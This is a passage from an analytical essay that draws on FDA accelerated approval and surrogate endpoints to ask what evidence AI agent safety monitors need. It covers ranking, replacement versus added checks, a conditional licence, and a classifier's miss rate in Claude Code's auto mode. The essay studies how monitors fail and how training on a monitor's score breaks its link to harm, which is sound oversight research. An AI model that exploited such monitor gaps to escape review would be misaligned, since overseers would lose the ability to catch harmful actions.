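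Many of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed think accelerated approval worked as intended in this case. The confirmatory trials were already running, and the FDA acted on their results. But the withdrawal took 16 months after a nearly unanimous vote, because by then many people wanted the drug to stay on the market.

### Are surrogates overused?

*Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) argues that the FDA relies on surrogates far more than the evidence justifies. Between 2009 and 2014, the FDA approved drugs for 55 cancer uses based on a surrogate. Nobody had published a trial-level validation for 36 of these uses, and the surrogate correlated highly with survival in only 3 of the other 19. The paper also cites a follow-up of 36 drugs approved on surrogates. After a median of 4.4 years, 5 had extended life in a randomised trial, 18 had failed to, and the effect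 of the other 13 on survival was unknown. Only one of the 18 had improved patients' quality of life.

They also doubt that surrogates save much time. A company can use the faster endpoint to test its drug in patients at an earlier stage of disease, whose cancers progress more slowly. The trial then takes as long as a survival trial in sicker patients, but the drug gets a larger market. They compare two drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer. T-DM1's maker measured survival in previously treated patients, and pertuzumab's maker measured progression in newly diagnosed patients. Each trial took roughly three and a half years from enrolment to results.

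These figures show that the FDA often accepted surrogates without the evidence that would separate good ones from bad ones. They don't show that most of the surrogates are bad. Many of them have never been tested, and a survival trial can miss a real benefit if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows.

Defenders can point to HIV, where accelerated approval brought the early antiviral drugs to patients sooner. The FDA now accepts an undetectable level of the virus in the blood as grounds for full approval. It also accepts lowered blood pressure as grounds for approval, whatever the drug's mechanism. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had gained 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

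*Proxy Praxis* (2025), a series by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues that shorter trials attract investment to diseases where outcomes take years to appear. Its best example is osteoporosis. A trial that counts fractures typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people and three to five years, and costs more than $500 million. A trial that measures bone density might need 500 to 1,000 people and less than 18 months. To show that bone density was a good enough substitute for fractures, a group of academics pooled 50 trials with more than 150,000 participants. The FDA accepted the measure in December 2025, 12 years after the group began its work.

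This success required the kind of trial-level evidence the critics want. At least one measure of bone density had an R-squared above 0.65 for fractures of the spine and for other fractures, although 0.65 is below IQWiG's threshold of 0.72. Fluoride is still a warning, because it raised bone density without preventing fractures. The Institute for Progress explains that fluoride changes the bone mineral itself and makes it brittle. Most other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that break down or build bone, so evidence from those drugs provides little information about one that works like fluoride.

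Both sides accept that weak surrogates are in use. The Institute for Progress cites a review in which 22 of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer had no published meta-analysis linking effects on the surrogate to effects on patients. The two sides disagree about how many people should receive an unconfirmed drug while others wait for an answer, and that depends on how long the answer takes.

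For most AI agents, the final outcome of a run arrives within hours rather than years, although measuring outcomes can require many runs and a lot of labelling. The defenders' argument is therefore weaker for monitors than for drugs. It is strongest when harm appears months later, as with a security flaw in code an agent has written, or when the system change is an urgent safety fix and waiting would leave users with the more dangerous version.

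### What each use of a monitor would need

The requirements below are an inference from the medical rules and the experiments on monitors. They are not an existing standard.

| Use of the monitor | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Ranking runs for review | Accuracy on runs and tasks that the monitor has not seen |
| Responding to a flag | A randomised comparison of harm with and without the response |
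| Replacing final outcomes when comparing versions | Effects on flags and on harm across many changes of the same class |

To test a monitor used for ranking, staff can read the highest-scoring runs and a random sample, then count the harmful runs in each. If 7.5% of the high-scoring runs are harmful, compared with 1% of random runs, reading about 150 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At fifty runs a day, staff would finish in six days. A poor ranking mainly wastes reading time, as long as nobody treats the unread runs as safe.

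A response needs less evidence if it is easier to reverse. Asking a user to confirm an action takes a few seconds, so a developer could start doing it with only evidence that the monitor is accurate, and run the randomised comparison during normal use. The same applies to a stop that saves the agent's work and lets the user resume it. A stop that could leave a database half changed needs testing in a sandbox first.

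Severe harm also justifies stepping in on weaker evidence, because preventing it is worth spoiling many tasks. But when unflagged runs get less scrutiny than they would have had without the monitor, more severe harm requires stronger evidence, because the monitor's mistakes let the harm through.

Comparing versions requires level 1 evidence, and even IQWiG's limit may be too low. If changes are as likely to raise flags as to lower them, and as likely to raise harm as to lower it, as in the earlier illustration, then at an R of exactly 0.85 about 18% of the changes that lowered flags would increase harm. That error rate might be tolerable for choosing which prompt to test next, but hardly for deciding whether an agent may handle medical records.

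The limit is also hard to reach. A developer who measured every effect with almost no noise and found an R of 0.90 would still need about 86 independent changes for the lower end of the 95% interval to reach 0.85. With an R of 0.95, 15 would be enough. A developer with fewer changes could use IQWiG's other route and accept a new version only if the whole confidence interval for its reduction in flags exceeded the surrogate threshold effect.

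### Adding a check and replacing one

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs are harmful, and that human reviewers catch 80 of the 100 while a developer's monitor catches 70. If the monitor works alongside the reviewers, between 0 and 20 harmful runs get through, depending on how many of the reviewers' misses it catches. If the monitor replaces the reviewers, 30 get through.

Now suppose that the developer's test was too optimistic and the monitor really catches only 50. With the reviewers still in place, at most 20 harms get through, as before. Without them, 50 do. An error in the evidence therefore can't make an added monitor more dangerous than having no monitor, while it translates directly into harm if the monitor is a replacement. (This assumes that the reviewers stay as careful as they were. They may relax because they trust the monitor, or tire of its false alarms, and a response to a flag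 can cause harm of its own.)

A replacement monitor has to perform about as well as the check it replaces. If reviewers are known to catch 80% of harms, a developer might want 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 75%. Even if the monitor also catches 80%, the developer would need about 400 harmful runs for an 80% chance of meeting that standard. At a harm rate of 1%, finding that many would mean searching about 40,000 runs.

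Similarly, in medicine, DeMets and colleagues think an unvalidated measurement can be useful as a supporting endpoint in a large trial, alongside the outcome that matters, but they oppose using it in place of that outcome.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces the person who approves the agent's actions. The classifier's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Because the classifier is a replacement, the main question is whether people would have missed more. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions favours auto mode, but it wasn't randomised. Assigning willing users to the two modes at random would give a much clearer answer.

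Before making such a switch, a developer can have people approve actions as usual while the classifier records what it would have blocked. This shows which harms the people miss and which the classifier misses. It can't show how people will behave once they no longer have to approve anything, so the developer still needs the randomised comparison.

### A conditional licence

Accelerated approval is one possible model for relying on a monitor before the evidence is complete. Suppose a company wants to release edits to its customer-feedback agent's prompt whenever the monitor raises fewer flags, without measuring harm each time. Whoever grants permission, preferably someone outside the team that writes the prompts, could set terms like these.

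| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Context of use | Prompt edits to this agent only, scored after step three by one fixed version of the monitor |
| Starting evidence | Thirty earlier edits with measured harm, and a fall in flags above the surrogate threshold effect |
| Confirmation | Measured harm for the next 20 edits that the company releases because of their flags |
| Deadline | Six months, after which permission lapses unless the results are in |
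| Audits | After confirmation, measured harm for a random fifth of released edits, plus randomly chosen audit runs |
| Withdrawal | Five or more of the 20 edits fail to reduce harm, or any edit raises it by more than a set amount |

The company should have the confirmation experiment running before it releases the first edit based on flags alone. The FDA learned that confirmation is harder once a drug is on sale, and a product team used to quick releases will likewise be reluctant to slow down.

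The withdrawal limit has to balance false alarms against missed problems. Suppose the limit is five failures in 20 released edits. If 10% of released edits truly fail to reduce harm, a rate the company has agreed to accept, 20 edits would reach the limit by chance about 4% of the time. If 30% fail, they would reach it about 76% of the time. These figures assume the company can tell whether each edit reduced harm. With noisy measurements, some good edits will look like failures, so the company would need more runs per edit or a higher limit.

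Withdrawal should also take effect at once. Genentech kept its approval during the appeal, and women kept taking the drug. A company that exceeds the limit can return to measuring harm for every edit the same day and argue about the monitor afterwards. The permission should lapse when the company changes the underlying model, adds a safeguard that acts after the monitor's reading, or trains the agent on the monitor's score, because any of these can break the relation between flags and harm.

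Some monitors could not get this kind of licence. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA would not consider accelerated approval for a drug if an adequate confirmatory trial isn't feasible. By the same reasoning, a developer who could never observe enough catastrophes to confirm a monitor shouldn't use the monitor's flags in place of other evidence that a new version is safe. The developer could still add the monitor to the existing checks.
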